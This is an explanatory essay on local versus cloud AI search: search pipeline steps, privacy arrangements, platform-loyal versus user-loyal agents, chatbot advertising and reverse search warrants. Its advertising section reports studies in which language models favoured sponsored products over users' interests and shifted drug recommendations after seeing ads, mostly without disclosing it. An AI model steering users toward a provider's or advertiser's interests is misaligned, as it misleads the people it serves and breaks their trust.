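# Local AI assistants and cloud search: control, privacy and who decides what users see

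## How a search works and which steps can run on a user's device

A web search engine finds online documents that match a question or a few words. Most people use one owned by a company, the provider. The provider receives the question on its servers, picks results from its own stored copy of the web and usually keeps a record of the exchange. Increasingly, its servers also write an answer and put the links underneath.

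A local assistant is an AI system that searches, ranks or summarises for a user and whose model runs on that user's own phone or computer. It could do some or all of this work. In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) argue that a search should start on the device and go to remote services only when the device cannot meet the need and the user agrees. Their reason is that every query to a server reveals what the user is looking for, and every uploaded document ends up on machines that someone else controls.

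Some steps of a search are more feasible to run on a user's device than others. For example, an employee on sick leave might ask whether her employer, which she names in the question, may dismiss her before she returns. Her contract and emails are on her laptop. The relevant law is on the web, along with anything journalists or former staff have written about the employer. A good answer needs both the private files and the public pages.

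### The steps of a search

Google divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. Before anyone types a query, a program called Googlebot finds and downloads web pages, and other software analyses their content and stores it in a searchable database called the index. When a query arrives, the search engine matches it against the index to produce results. An index of the open web is too large for any laptop to hold, but phones and computers have for years built much smaller indexes of their users' own files.

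Next the system interprets the query, because people seldom use the words that would find the best documents. The chatbot ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more narrower queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, for a particular drug. When rewriting a question, ChatGPT can also use facts saved from earlier conversations and a rough location inferred from the user's internet address. The location matters a good deal for the employee, because dismissal law differs by country.

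Retrieval then picks a shortlist of candidate documents from the index. The older method is to match keywords, usually with a standard formula called BM25. BM25 gives a document points for each query word it contains, with more points for words that are rare across the collection. In a folder of work emails, "dismissal" counts for more than "meeting". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With the settings that Zerhoudi and colleagues used, two occurrences in a document of average length are worth about 1.4 times as much as one, ten are worth about 2.2 times as much, and no number of repetitions is worth more than 2.5 times. The formula also marks down long documents, which contain more of every word because of their length. BM25 is quick, and anyone can work out why a document scored as it did. But if the employee types "dismiss" and "sick leave", it will miss a contract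 clause headed "termination during incapacity".

Embeddings deal with that problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. The experiments for *As We May Search* used lists of 384 numbers, produced by a model small enough to run on any recent laptop. The system computes an embedding for every passage in advance and another for the query when it arrives. It then multiplies the query's list by each passage's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The passages with the highest sums make the shortlist. The clause on incapacity can now score well against a question about sick leave even though the two share no important word. But preparing 100,000 short passages on an Apple laptop took about three minutes with embeddings, compared with about two seconds for BM25.

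Many systems run both keyword and embedding searches and merge the two ranked lists. One common method ignores the raw scores and uses only each document's position. A document in position *r* of a list receives 1/(60 + *r*) points, multiplied by that list's weight, and the system ranks documents by their total points. A document that ranks fairly high on both lists can therefore beat one that ranks very high on only one. Zerhoudi and colleagues also tried this method, with weights of 0.7 for embeddings and 0.3 for keywords.

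Ranking puts the shortlist in order. For a small collection, the retrieval score may be enough to set the order, while a web search engine also uses other factors. Google, for example, uses the user's location and device. Software can also re-rank the shortlist, which means ordering it again by another rule. A local assistant could use this step to apply the employee's own preferences, such as placing government guidance above law firms' sales pages.

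To write an answer, most current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software pastes the top-ranked passages into a language model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. Zerhoudi and colleagues used the top five. The model can then answer from text that was never in its training data, such as a private contract, and the user can check the answer against the passages. Content from a page outside the top five can appear in the answer only if the model learned it in training, so whoever controls retrieval and ranking determines most of what the answer can contain.

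Finally, the system may log the exchange. Apple's February 2026 notice *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, which predates the newest version of its assistant Siri, allows the company to keep transcripts of requests for up to two years under a random identifier instead of the user's account. Providers benefit from keeping such records because they use them to improve the next version of the search. An assistant that runs on a user's device can keep its history there.

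### Four arrangements

Retrieval, ranking and answer writing can each run on a provider's servers or on the user's device. In fully remote search, all three run on the provider's servers.

Confidential computing leaves the work on servers but runs it inside hardware designed to keep the servers' operator from reading the data. Google announced its version in *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025). In outline, the user's device first requires cryptographic evidence of what software the server is running, a check called remote attestation. It then encrypts the request so that only the protected environment on the server can decrypt it. A processor feature isolates the program running there from the rest of the machine, including the software the operator uses to manage it. Requests also pass through relays run by third parties, so Google should not be able to link a query to the user's internet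 address (InfoQ, 2025).

In hybrid search, a provider's index supplies candidate results, and the user's device ranks them and writes the answer. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), uses "hybrid" more loosely for any product that works on the device when it can and sends harder requests to the cloud. Such a product may still leave all the ranking of web pages to a provider. The narrower meaning matters more for who decides what users see, because the final choice among the candidates happens on the user's device.

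Fully local search runs every step on the device, over documents stored there.

The table adapts a comparison by Zerhoudi and colleagues, who cover retrieval, ranking, answer writing and offline use. The remaining rows fill in the other steps of a search. (Their comparison has a fifth design, federated search, in which many machines search their own documents under a coordinating server. It has little bearing on a single user.)

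| | Fully remote search | Confidential computing | Hybrid search | Fully local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Provider | Provider | Provider for the web, device for the user's files | Device |
| Interpreting the query | Provider | Provider, in protected hardware | Device | Device |
| Retrieval | Provider | Provider, in protected hardware | Provider | Device |
| Ranking | Provider | Provider, in protected hardware | Device | Device |
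| Writing the answer | Provider | Provider, in protected hardware | Device | Device |
| Log | Provider | No content if the design holds; the provider may record size and timing | Provider can log the query; the rest stays on the device | Device |
| What leaves the device | The question, location data and any files the user uploads | The question and attached files, encrypted | The search query and requests for the pages the assistant opens | Nothing |
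| Works offline | No | No | Only for files on the device | Yes |

The hybrid column slightly overstates the device's role. The device's software can reorder the candidates, but the provider has already chosen them from billions of pages, and the device never receives the pages the provider leaves out. In another version, the device sends an embedding of the query instead of its words. This requires a remote index built with the same embedding model, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of the text from the embedding.

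### The sick-leave question in each arrangement

Suppose the employee puts her question to a chatbot with fully remote search. The service rewrites it into something like "dismissal during sick leave" plus the employer's name, adds a country, and runs the query against a web index. The provider's software ranks the pages and its model writes the answer. The service doesn't use her contract unless she uploads it. If she does, the provider holds the contract, her employer's name and the fact that she is ill, quite possibly under an account in her name.

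With confidential computing in its pure form, all of that happens inside the sealed environment. She can attach the contract and her manager's emails, and the operator should be unable to read them if the hardware and the attestation work as designed. Zerhoudi and colleagues also place retrieval inside the protected hardware. Apple runs large models in such hardware but sends web lookups through a separate search service. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy* notice from October 2026, when a Siri request needs the web, the request "or a subset of it" may be sent to Apple and stored there. In such a system, the web query is less well protected than the contract.

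A hybrid search can start from her files. The model on her laptop finds the notice clause and the relevant emails, then writes a query for the missing part, the law on dismissal during illness in her country. The provider returns candidate pages. The laptop ranks them against the facts in the contract, opens the best few and writes the answer. The query can leave out her employer's name, but the search will then probably miss any page about how that employer has treated other sick staff. Even without the name, the query reveals something about her situation. Zerhoudi and colleagues make the same point about lawyers, whose searches in a public legal database can reveal facts about their private cases.

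Fully local search gives away the least information, but it covers only what is already on the laptop, so it answers about half of her question. It will find the notice clause and the email in which her manager asked when she would be back, but not the statute, unless she once saved a copy. The model may well produce a confident sentence about the law from its training data, but the law may have changed since, and she would have no retrieved passage to check the sentence against.

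### From the Memex to laptop models

In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the Memex, an imaginary desk-sized device in which a person would store books, records and letters and link them into trails. He called it "a sort of mechanized private file and library". In the 2000s, Google Desktop, Windows Desktop Search and Apple's Spotlight built part of this by indexing the files on a computer, mostly by keyword. In 2019 Martin Kleppmann and colleagues set out a broader principle in *Local-first software*, that programs should keep data under the user's control, work without a network and remain usable for the long term. Small language models can now match by meaning and write answers, which desktop search could not do. Google's Chrome browser includes one that summarises text on the device. Larger open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can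 download and run, are also catching up with cloud models. Saad-Falcon and Narayan estimate in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* that they lag by 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks.

### Products in late 2026

ChatGPT's web search runs entirely on remote servers. OpenAI's servers rewrite the question and often send the new queries to outside search companies, without the user's account details or internet address. OpenAI says it sends queries to Microsoft's Bing for some business and university customers. Assistants built into desktop programs can also run remotely. EFF points out that Microsoft's Copilot appears inside the desktop versions of Word and Excel, but the processing probably happens on Microsoft's servers.

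Apple's Siri AI, announced in June, uses two kinds of model, one on the device and one on Private Cloud Compute, the company's confidential-computing service (Apple, 2026). The Spotlight index of the user's own content works entirely on the device. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in remarks published by 9to5Mac that a component called the system orchestrator handles some requests locally and forwards more sophisticated ones to the servers. A forwarded request can include private material from the local index. All Things How gives the example of an email about a potluck dinner, for which the orchestrator might attach the user's text messages to the request. Ahmed (2026) reported in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* that by September Siri on the iPhone could draw on messages and emails to answer questions.

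Web lookups go separately through Apple's search service, according to Apple's privacy notice for these features. Some of the newer features now depend on Google's servers, and *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) describes the prompt that Apple introduced for them in July. The employee's single question to Siri might therefore involve a local index, a sealed server and an ordinary web search, each with different rules.

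When Google's confidential-computing service launched in November 2025, it supported suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of voice recordings, neither of which is a general web search.

People who want hybrid search in the strict sense still mostly have to build it themselves. *Searching the Web with agents*, a tutorial from mid-2026, explains how to do this with free software. Llamafile runs an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the user's computer. SearXNG, a search tool that the user also hosts, forwards queries to outside engines and collects their results. The model alternates between searching and opening pages until it has enough information to answer. Commercial products divide the work differently. For example, Perplexity's Hybrid Compute gives the sensitive parts of a task to a local model and the rest to a cloud model, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute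 splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*.

The components of fully local search exist separately. Microsoft's *Find files fast with improved Windows search* (2025) describes a search by meaning on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a built-in AI chip. A user can type "budget deck" and find a file named "Q2_financial_review.pptx". The feature returns files but does not write an answer. The same computers include Phi Silica, a small language model that, according to Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components*, performs its language tasks entirely on the device. Microsoft's own interests have still influenced what the search box shows, despite local processing. Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft unveils major Windows 11 search experience overhaul*, reported in July that Microsoft was only then moving to put local results first and remove promotional content.

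People can set up the whole sequence on their own machines. LM Studio and Ollama run downloaded models, and OpenJarvis, the framework Saad-Falcon and Narayan helped build, adds local memory and connections to the user's files and calendar. Such a system is no longer fully local if its owner lets it search the web. To check where a feature runs, EFF suggests disconnecting the device from the internet and trying the feature again. If it still works, it probably runs on the device, though the test cannot show what the feature sends when the device is online.

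## What it means for the user to control the search

The case for searching with a local assistant rests on six premises:

1. Whoever runs a search shapes what the user sees.
2. Providers' interests differ from their users' interests.
3. Running the search on the user's device moves the power to shape it to the user.
4. Running it there exposes less about the user.
5. A search run this way can be good enough.
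6. The user can check how it ranked the results.

The first premise follows from how a search works, because a page that the ranking leaves out can hardly affect the answer. Experiments have also found that the order of results can change people's opinions. This section tests the second and third premises, which the argument about control depends on. If providers wanted exactly what their users want, it would matter little who ranked the results, privacy aside. And if running the software on a laptop did not reduce the provider's power, users would gain little by doing so.

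### Agents that work for a platform

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that providers' interests differ from users' and that users should have agents of their own. They expect AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, to take over most of what people now do online, including search. They distinguish platform agents, which a platform company controls and which serve the company's interests, from agent advocates, which users control and which serve only their users' interests. A real assistant may fall anywhere between the two.

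The argument starts with intermediaries in general, which differ in three ways. First, an intermediary may represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go back and forth between parties, as a matchmaker does. Second, it may serve the interests of the people it deals with or somebody else's, and keep more or less of the value for itself. Third, it may only carry messages, or it may determine what the parties can do. Today's large platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and determine what their users can do. eBay, for example, detects and blocks users who try to exchange contact details. A search engine also fits this description fairly well, because it stands between readers and websites, earns money from advertisers and decides which pages a reader has a real chance of finding.

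Kapoor and colleagues expect four kinds of harm if platform companies also control people's agents:

- Surveillance would do more damage. Targeted advertising currently works on statistical patterns across millions of people, and most individuals ignore most of it. An agent that has handled someone's messages and errands for years would know that person "like a close friend", and the company could use this to influence one individual at a time.
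- Companies would have more power over markets. A shopper who does some independent research can still escape a platform's preferred products. Someone who leaves the research to the platform's agent can't, and the agent can favour the company's own products or those of firms that pay. Switching would also become harder, because a rival's agent would have to learn about the user from nothing.
- Companies would have more power over attention. People who read several sites come across some variety. A single agent that reads the web for them chooses both what they hear about and how to word it.
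- Companies could enforce their rules more tightly. The training that stops a model from helping with dangerous requests can also stop it from helping with anything else the company dislikes, before the user has done anything.

These predictions rest mostly on evidence from older platforms, such as reports that Amazon placed its own brands above better-rated products. There are stronger reasons to expect platform companies to dominate. They already have the users and data on how those users work, and they need to earn back the billions they have spent on AI.

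### How a provider's interests can change a ranking

A difference of interests matters to the user only if it changes what she sees. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, propose a way to measure that. Their subject is attentional agency, which means a person's ability to direct attention according to her own goals. They model three parties: a user, a platform, and an advertiser or anyone else who wants the user's attention. (Confusingly, they call the user the "agent" and the advertiser the "advocate", nearly the reverse of Kapoor and colleagues' terms.)

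The value of a ranked list to the user is

*U* = *δ*₁*u*₁ + *δ*₂*u*₂ + *δ*₃*u*₃ + …

where *u*₁ is how much she values the item in first place and *δ*₁ is how much attention that place gets. A common choice for the attention weights is 1/log₂(*n* + 1) for position *n*, which gives 1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the first three places. The advertiser's value, *V*, uses the same weights with the advertiser's own valuations. The platform then picks the order that maximises

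*λU* + (1 − *λ*)*V*

given what it knows about the user. The number *λ* (lambda) is the weight the platform gives to the user, from 0 to 1. "Pull" is the value the user gets, divided by what she would get if *λ* were 1. "Push" is the value the advertiser gets, divided by what it would get if *λ* were 0.

Suppose the platform has three pages to rank for the employee on sick leave. Government guidance is worth 10 to her, a trade union's explanation is worth 6, and a law firm's sales page is worth 2. The law firm cares only about its own page, which it also values at 10. If the guidance always stays above the union's page, the platform can put the law firm's page first, second or third.

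| Place of the law firm's page | Value to the user | Pull | Push | Platform chooses this when *λ* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.3 | 0.76 | 1 | below 0.56 |
| Second | 14.3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | between 0.56 and 0.71 |
| Third | 14.8 | 1 | 0.5 | above 0.71 |

A platform that gave the user 60% of the weight would put the law firm second. The user would lose less than 4% of the value she could have had and would probably never notice. Imposing the same small loss across a billion searches could be worth a great deal to advertisers.

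The interests need not conflict. If the employee is looking for a lawyer, the firm's page may be what she wants most, and pull and push can both equal 1. Better AI can help a platform understand her situation more precisely, which can improve both the pages it finds for her and its ability to sell her attention. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, the net effect depends on which of the two improves more.

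The measure has two limits that matter for local search. It uses people's behaviour as evidence of what they value, so someone who regularly clicks on things she later regrets would appear well served. It also compares a platform only with the best the same platform could do. A local assistant that gave the user all the weight would score a perfect pull of 1, even if it searched a poor index with a weak model. The user might be better off with a cloud service that scored 0.96.

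### Advertising in AI assistants

*Push and Pull* (2024) described the advertisers' role in AI assistants, in its table of platforms, as "as of yet undetermined on most platforms". In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that ChatGPT would carry ads. He had once called advertising a "last resort" business model, as the trade outlet Storyboard18 noted at the time of the confirmation. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial on 9 February for logged-in American adults on the free tier and on Go, its cheapest subscription.

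By the end of August, ChatGPT advertising was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put the annual rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. The jump came right after Cyber Monday and may not last, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising is still a small part of it. Google's assistant Gemini is also moving toward advertising, according to The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026).

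Before the trial began, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that it would label them and keep them separate, and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The trial placed ads below the answer and kept them away from health, mental health and politics. The employee's question concerns both an illness and a contract, so it might or might not be kept free of ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and the system then runs an auction to choose an ad.

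If OpenAI keeps these promises, advertisers buy space beside the answer but have no say in it. OpenAI's interests would still differ from users' interests, since it earns more when they notice and act on the ads, but less than if advertisers could pay for placement inside the text. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* described reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content within responses. Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, answered in January that ads would not influence what ChatGPT tells people, but users cannot confirm this from the outside.

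*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in situations where the company's revenue conflicted with the user's welfare, and found that a majority favoured the company in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. In a separate test, GPT 5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time. The models' makers have since improved on them, and the experiments do not show how any company's live service behaves. They do show that if a company wanted to tilt its assistant's answers, the model would do little to prevent it.

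An ad can also sway a model without any instruction to promote the product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study of 12 models and 33 cases written by physicians. Placing a clearly labelled drug ad in the model's input, ahead of the patient's details, raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The models mentioned the ad in only about a third of cases, according to a Russian account of the study, *Реклама лекарства перед вопросом сдвигала выбор препарата у 12 чат-ботов* (Хусаинов, 2026).

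The label made little difference because the reader was a language model. OpenAI is therefore right to promise separation, and keeping that promise depends on the ad's text never entering the model's input. A local assistant has a similar problem, because if it opens a web page with an ad at the top, the ad enters its input along with the article, no matter who owns the computer.

People are not good at spotting this kind of influence. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, studied undisclosed advertising in chatbot replies. Many participants said that the AI had influenced their decisions.

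The second premise is therefore true of services funded by advertising, and less true of others. Someone who pays for ChatGPT Plus sees no ads, and OpenAI keeps that person's subscription by being useful. Free users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Wojtowicz and colleagues had suggested a similar option, in which people pay for a service free of push. A company's interests may still differ from its subscribers', since it may want to steer them towards its own products or make it hard for them to leave.

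### Agents that work for the user

Kapoor and colleagues propose giving each side of a transaction its own agent. A user's agent would read platforms for the user, avoiding their tracking and advertising, and deal directly with other people's agents. It would still need a matchmaking service to find things, but it could monitor that service for bad behaviour and switch to another more easily than a person could.

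They don't expect this to happen without help. They want governments to fund capable open models and affordable computing power, so that agents do not depend on the companies they are supposed to resist. Standards bodies should agree on common protocols for agents, and on credentials that identify the model an agent uses and who is responsible for it. Independent clearing houses, modelled on those that handle card payments, would watch for fraud and collusion between agents. Competition regulators should stop platforms from blocking users' agents and make sure that users can take their data elsewhere.

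In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, first published under another title in October 2024, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why this should be possible now, when earlier attempts to loosen platforms' hold mostly failed. They fault the recommender systems that fill social media feeds for relying on mass surveillance, concentrating power, treating clicks as a guide to what people really want, and weakening people's control over their own attention.

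The first two faults have a common cause. A conventional recommender learns what a video or post is about largely from how millions of people react to it, and it learns what a user likes by comparing her behaviour with theirs. Only a company that has data on an enormous number of clicks can do this well, and doing it well brings in more users and clicks. A language model can read the post itself and judge how well it matches the user's own description of what she wants. The quality of the match then depends mainly on the model, so data on other people's behaviour gives a company less of an advantage.

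Lazar and colleagues describe four parts that such a recommender would need: a description of the user's preferences that she can inspect and correct, a record of what it has already shown her, a way of finding candidates, and a model that ranks them. She could ask why it had shown her something and edit the preference behind that choice. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) calls agents that filter in this way without collecting behavioural data "Attention Guardians", and he expects platforms to try to restrict them.

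Like feeds, search engines learn from clicks, and a local model could re-rank their results by reading the pages. But someone has to supply the results to re-rank, and Lazar and colleagues concede that this may require a single central index. They reply that the index's owner need not also run the ranking and the rest of the platform. The owner would then have less power than Google has today, though still a good deal.

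Neither group treats where the software runs as very important. Kapoor and colleagues say that an agent advocate could run on local hardware or on "an encrypted private cloud". In 2025 they thought that running one entirely on a device would be infeasible "for some time". At about the same time, Lazar and colleagues thought that consumer devices might be able to run the best models then available within two years. (Seth Lazar is an author of both papers.) Both groups want an agent that is loyal to its user, and a local model is one way to get it.

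### Four meanings of control

The third premise treats control as a single thing that moves from the provider's servers to the user's laptop along with the model. People who say that a user controls an assistant may mean any of four things:

- The model runs on the user's own device.
- The user decides when and how the assistant changes, including its model, its instructions and the search services it calls.
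- The assistant follows the user's goals. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, distinguish this from ability. An agent may be very capable and serve somebody else, so they propose asking of every assistant, "whom does it serve?"
- The user can leave for another assistant and take along whatever made the old one useful, such as saved preferences and history.

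These often come apart. The table applies them to four cases.

| | Runs on the user's device | User decides what changes | Follows the user's goals | User can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone assistant that the phone's maker updates | Yes | No | Where they suit the maker | With difficulty |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | No | Yes, within the licence | Mostly | Yes |
| Local model with its developer's slant or refusals | Yes | Yes, with some skill | Except where the slant or refusals apply | Yes |
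| Local assistant on its default settings | Yes | In principle | Only if whoever chose the defaults shares them | In principle |

The maker of a phone assistant picks the model, writes its hidden instructions and chooses which search service it calls. An update can change any of these overnight, and declining updates is rarely sensible because they often fix security holes too. Local processing can still serve a company's interests. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft was still working to remove promotional content from the Windows search box. A maker that earns its money from phone sales may have less reason to tilt results than one that sells advertising, but that difference comes from the business model and would be the same if the assistant ran on the maker's servers.

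**The rented server.** The user, or a small firm working for her, chooses an open-weight model to run on a rented server, keeps the version she likes and writes the ranking instructions. The company that rents out the server charges for computing time and gains nothing from putting a law firm's page above a trade union's. If it raises its prices or shuts down, she can copy the same model to a competitor's server. She has more control over her results than the owner of the phone does, even though the model may run in another country. However, the server's operator may be able to read her questions unless the machine uses confidential computing. The model's licence could also restrict how she uses it. Kapoor and colleagues expect companies such as Meta and Google to forbid uses of their open models that draw revenue away from their platforms.

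A model that runs on the user's own computer still has the opinions and refusals its developers trained into it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Chinese developers, who are among the leaders in open models, have to comply with the Communist Party's rules. The local do-it-yourself search tool from mid-2026 uses one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. This could matter when the user asks about Chinese politics, though it may never matter for a question about sick leave.

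Open weights offer a remedy. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which it described as unbiased and factual. An ordinary user could not have retrained the model herself, but she could download the result. She would then be relying on Perplexity's judgement of what counts as unbiased. A refusal, which anyone can see, is also easier to remove than a slight preference for some kinds of source. Kapoor and colleagues warn that people may not always be able to get around this sort of censorship.

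Lazar and colleagues report that when feeds offer controls, only a small minority of people use them. If a local assistant behaves like other software, most of its owners will keep the search service, ranking instructions and model that came with it. They formally have every kind of control, but in practice whoever chose the defaults made their decisions for them. What matters for these owners is therefore the third meaning of control, whose goals the assistant follows. A user who never opens the settings is better off with a provider that serves her interests than with a program on her own laptop that serves someone else's.

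Running a model locally is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control, since the user of the rented server has a good deal of control and the owner of the phone, which runs its model locally, has little. Running a model locally does make some kinds of control easier to obtain. A model file on a laptop stays the same until somebody replaces it, while a provider can change a cloud service for all its users at once without telling them. Someone who has both the model and the software can also keep using them after the developer loses interest or changes its business.

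A more careful version of the third premise is that running the assistant locally gives the user power over the ranking if she, or someone loyal to her, also controls the model and its updates. Even then, in hybrid search, the employee's laptop could move the law firm's page to third place but could not restore a trade union page the provider had left out.

### Objections and replies

Most people may simply prefer the platform's assistant. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that platform companies have more data, computing power and engineers, as well as established security practices, and that hundreds of millions of people already use their chatbots despite the alternatives. ChatGPT alone now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some of the risks they describe would justify promoting agent advocates, and that society should move as far in that direction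 as it safely can. That is a reason to want such agents, but it doesn't explain why anyone would switch to one. Lazar and colleagues are franker about the related worry that people dislike managing their own feeds. They write that there is "no easy solution" and leave the problem to interface designers. They are probably right that good design matters most here, since few people will put up with a worse search for the sake of a principle. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents, and expect small companies to do it for them.

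Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. Models misunderstand instructions or follow them in ways their users did not intend, and this can happen with an agent advocate as easily as with a platform agent. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and call for better ways to control agents, along with credentials that certify an agent's duty to its user. An unreliable agent built to serve the user is still preferable to an equally unreliable one built to serve an advertiser. But the platform agent may be more reliable, because a large company can afford more people to find and fix its mistakes.

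Another objection is that the small companies that are supposed to build the advocates also need money, and may start to behave like platforms once they have enough users. OpenAI, though it doesn't build agent advocates, shows how quickly a company can change its mind about advertising. Kapoor and colleagues consider open-weight models "likely essential" for this reason. If a company turns against its users, the users or a competitor can carry on with the last version they trusted. This protects people better against a sudden reversal than against a slow one, because an old model gradually falls behind and somebody has to pay for the next.

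Funding is also a problem for the wider web. Advertising pays for many of the pages that an assistant reads, and for free access to ChatGPT for people who might not otherwise pay. An assistant that uses the information without showing the ads breaks what Wojtowicz and colleagues call the "attentional bargain" between readers and publishers. They hope that subscriptions could eventually bring publishers more money than advertising does. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a user's agent could make many tiny payments, deciding whether each article was worth the price. The agent might even read an article before buying it, and then provably forget it if it decided not to buy. These ideas are for a market that does not yet exist, so for now people who avoid ads altogether rely partly on the people who see them.

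Kapoor and colleagues describe agent advocates as a "pareto improvement" on the likely course of events, which would mean that some people gain and nobody loses. But they also say platform companies would lose revenue and market power. The claim makes more sense if it covers only users, and even then it assumes somebody replaces the advertising revenue.

Past attempts to decentralise technology have a poor record, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Third-party filters for social media, for example, have largely stalled. They argue that agents differ from these earlier alternatives. A new social network is useless until one's friends join, whereas an agent can read the existing networks for its user and so weaken their hold. A company can also build such an agent without anyone's permission, provided that good enough models are available. Their argument is stronger for search than for social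 media in that a person can change search tools without persuading anyone else to switch. But a new search tool needs access to an index of the web, which the companies that own the large ones can refuse.

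## What a search reveals to the provider, and how to hide it

A local assistant that searches a provider's index has to send the provider some data. The fourth premise is that this exposes less about the user than an ordinary search. Whether that is true depends on what the device sends, how long the provider keeps it and who else can obtain it.

### What logs and chat histories disclose

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, for researchers to study. It had replaced each user's name with a number. Within days Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of The New York Times had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with the surname Arnold. Her other searches included "numb fingers" and "60 single men". AOL apologised and withdrew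 the file, but other people had already copied it.

The numbers hid people's names but still linked each person's searches. The employee on sick leave would be about as easy to find in such a log. Thousands of people might search for dismissal during illness, but over a month her searches could also include her town, her employer, her medicine and her own name.

A chat history usually reveals more than a search log, because people explain their circumstances to a chatbot in full sentences and attach documents. Companies keep copies of even "temporary" chats for a limited time. In August 2026, according to EFF, Google's Gemini kept them for 72 hours, and ChatGPT and Claude kept them for 30 days. Most AI companies also have people read some of the output to check its accuracy. Links that users created to share a chat with a friend have appeared in search results.

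### Warrants for everyone who searched a phrase

In a reverse search, police have no suspect and ask a company to identify everyone who was near a certain place or searched for a certain phrase. With most warrants, they name a suspect and ask for that person's records. Reverse searches are practical only because one company holds the records of millions of people.

Police in Pennsylvania used Google search records to identify a rapist. Investigators guessed that whoever attacked a woman in 2016 had looked her up beforehand, so they obtained a warrant for a week of Google searches, TechSpot reported. Google found that someone had searched for her address twice, a few hours before the attack, from an internet connection at John Kurtz's home. The police, who had not previously suspected Kurtz, began watching him, obtained a DNA sample and found a match.

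Other warrants have covered far more people. Courthouse News' *Colorado district attorney cannot serve Google with overbroad reverse search warrant* describes one from Fort Collins, where someone had assaulted a homeowner. The police wanted data on people who had made any of five searches during an 18-day period. Google would have needed weeks or months just to narrow billions of users to a shortlist of a million. Judge Juan Villaseñor cancelled the warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the disclosure of customers' records, because it covered too much material and unduly burdened Google. He rejected Google's claim under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. His ruling therefore protects users only while it takes Google a lot of work to search its records this way, and software keeps reducing that work.

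In 2023 the US Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reports that Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but fought this one in secret. Google argued that the demand would expose innocent people to scrutiny for political searches. *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"* (Aldrete, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was contesting another keyword warrant, from the Las Vegas police in a homicide case.

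Google has long resisted such demands. The Justice Department subpoenaed two months of its users' queries, but in March 2006 a federal judge excluded them from the subpoena. Battelle (2006), in *Google Wins (For The Most Part) Against DOJ*, praised the company for going to court when several others had complied. A legal scholar quoted by Abdalla and Ross (2026), in *Exploring the Human Rights Implications of “Reverse Searches” Across Jurisdictions*, says existing law mostly protects people whom the police have already identified as targets, so users who merely turn up in a reverse search have few chances to object. In practice, they depend on the provider's willingness to object for them.

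### The law in late 2026

American courts disagree about whether the Fourth Amendment covers search terms. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to somebody else, such as a bank. In 2018 the Supreme Court made an exception for the location records that phone companies collect, partly because nobody can carry a working phone without creating them.

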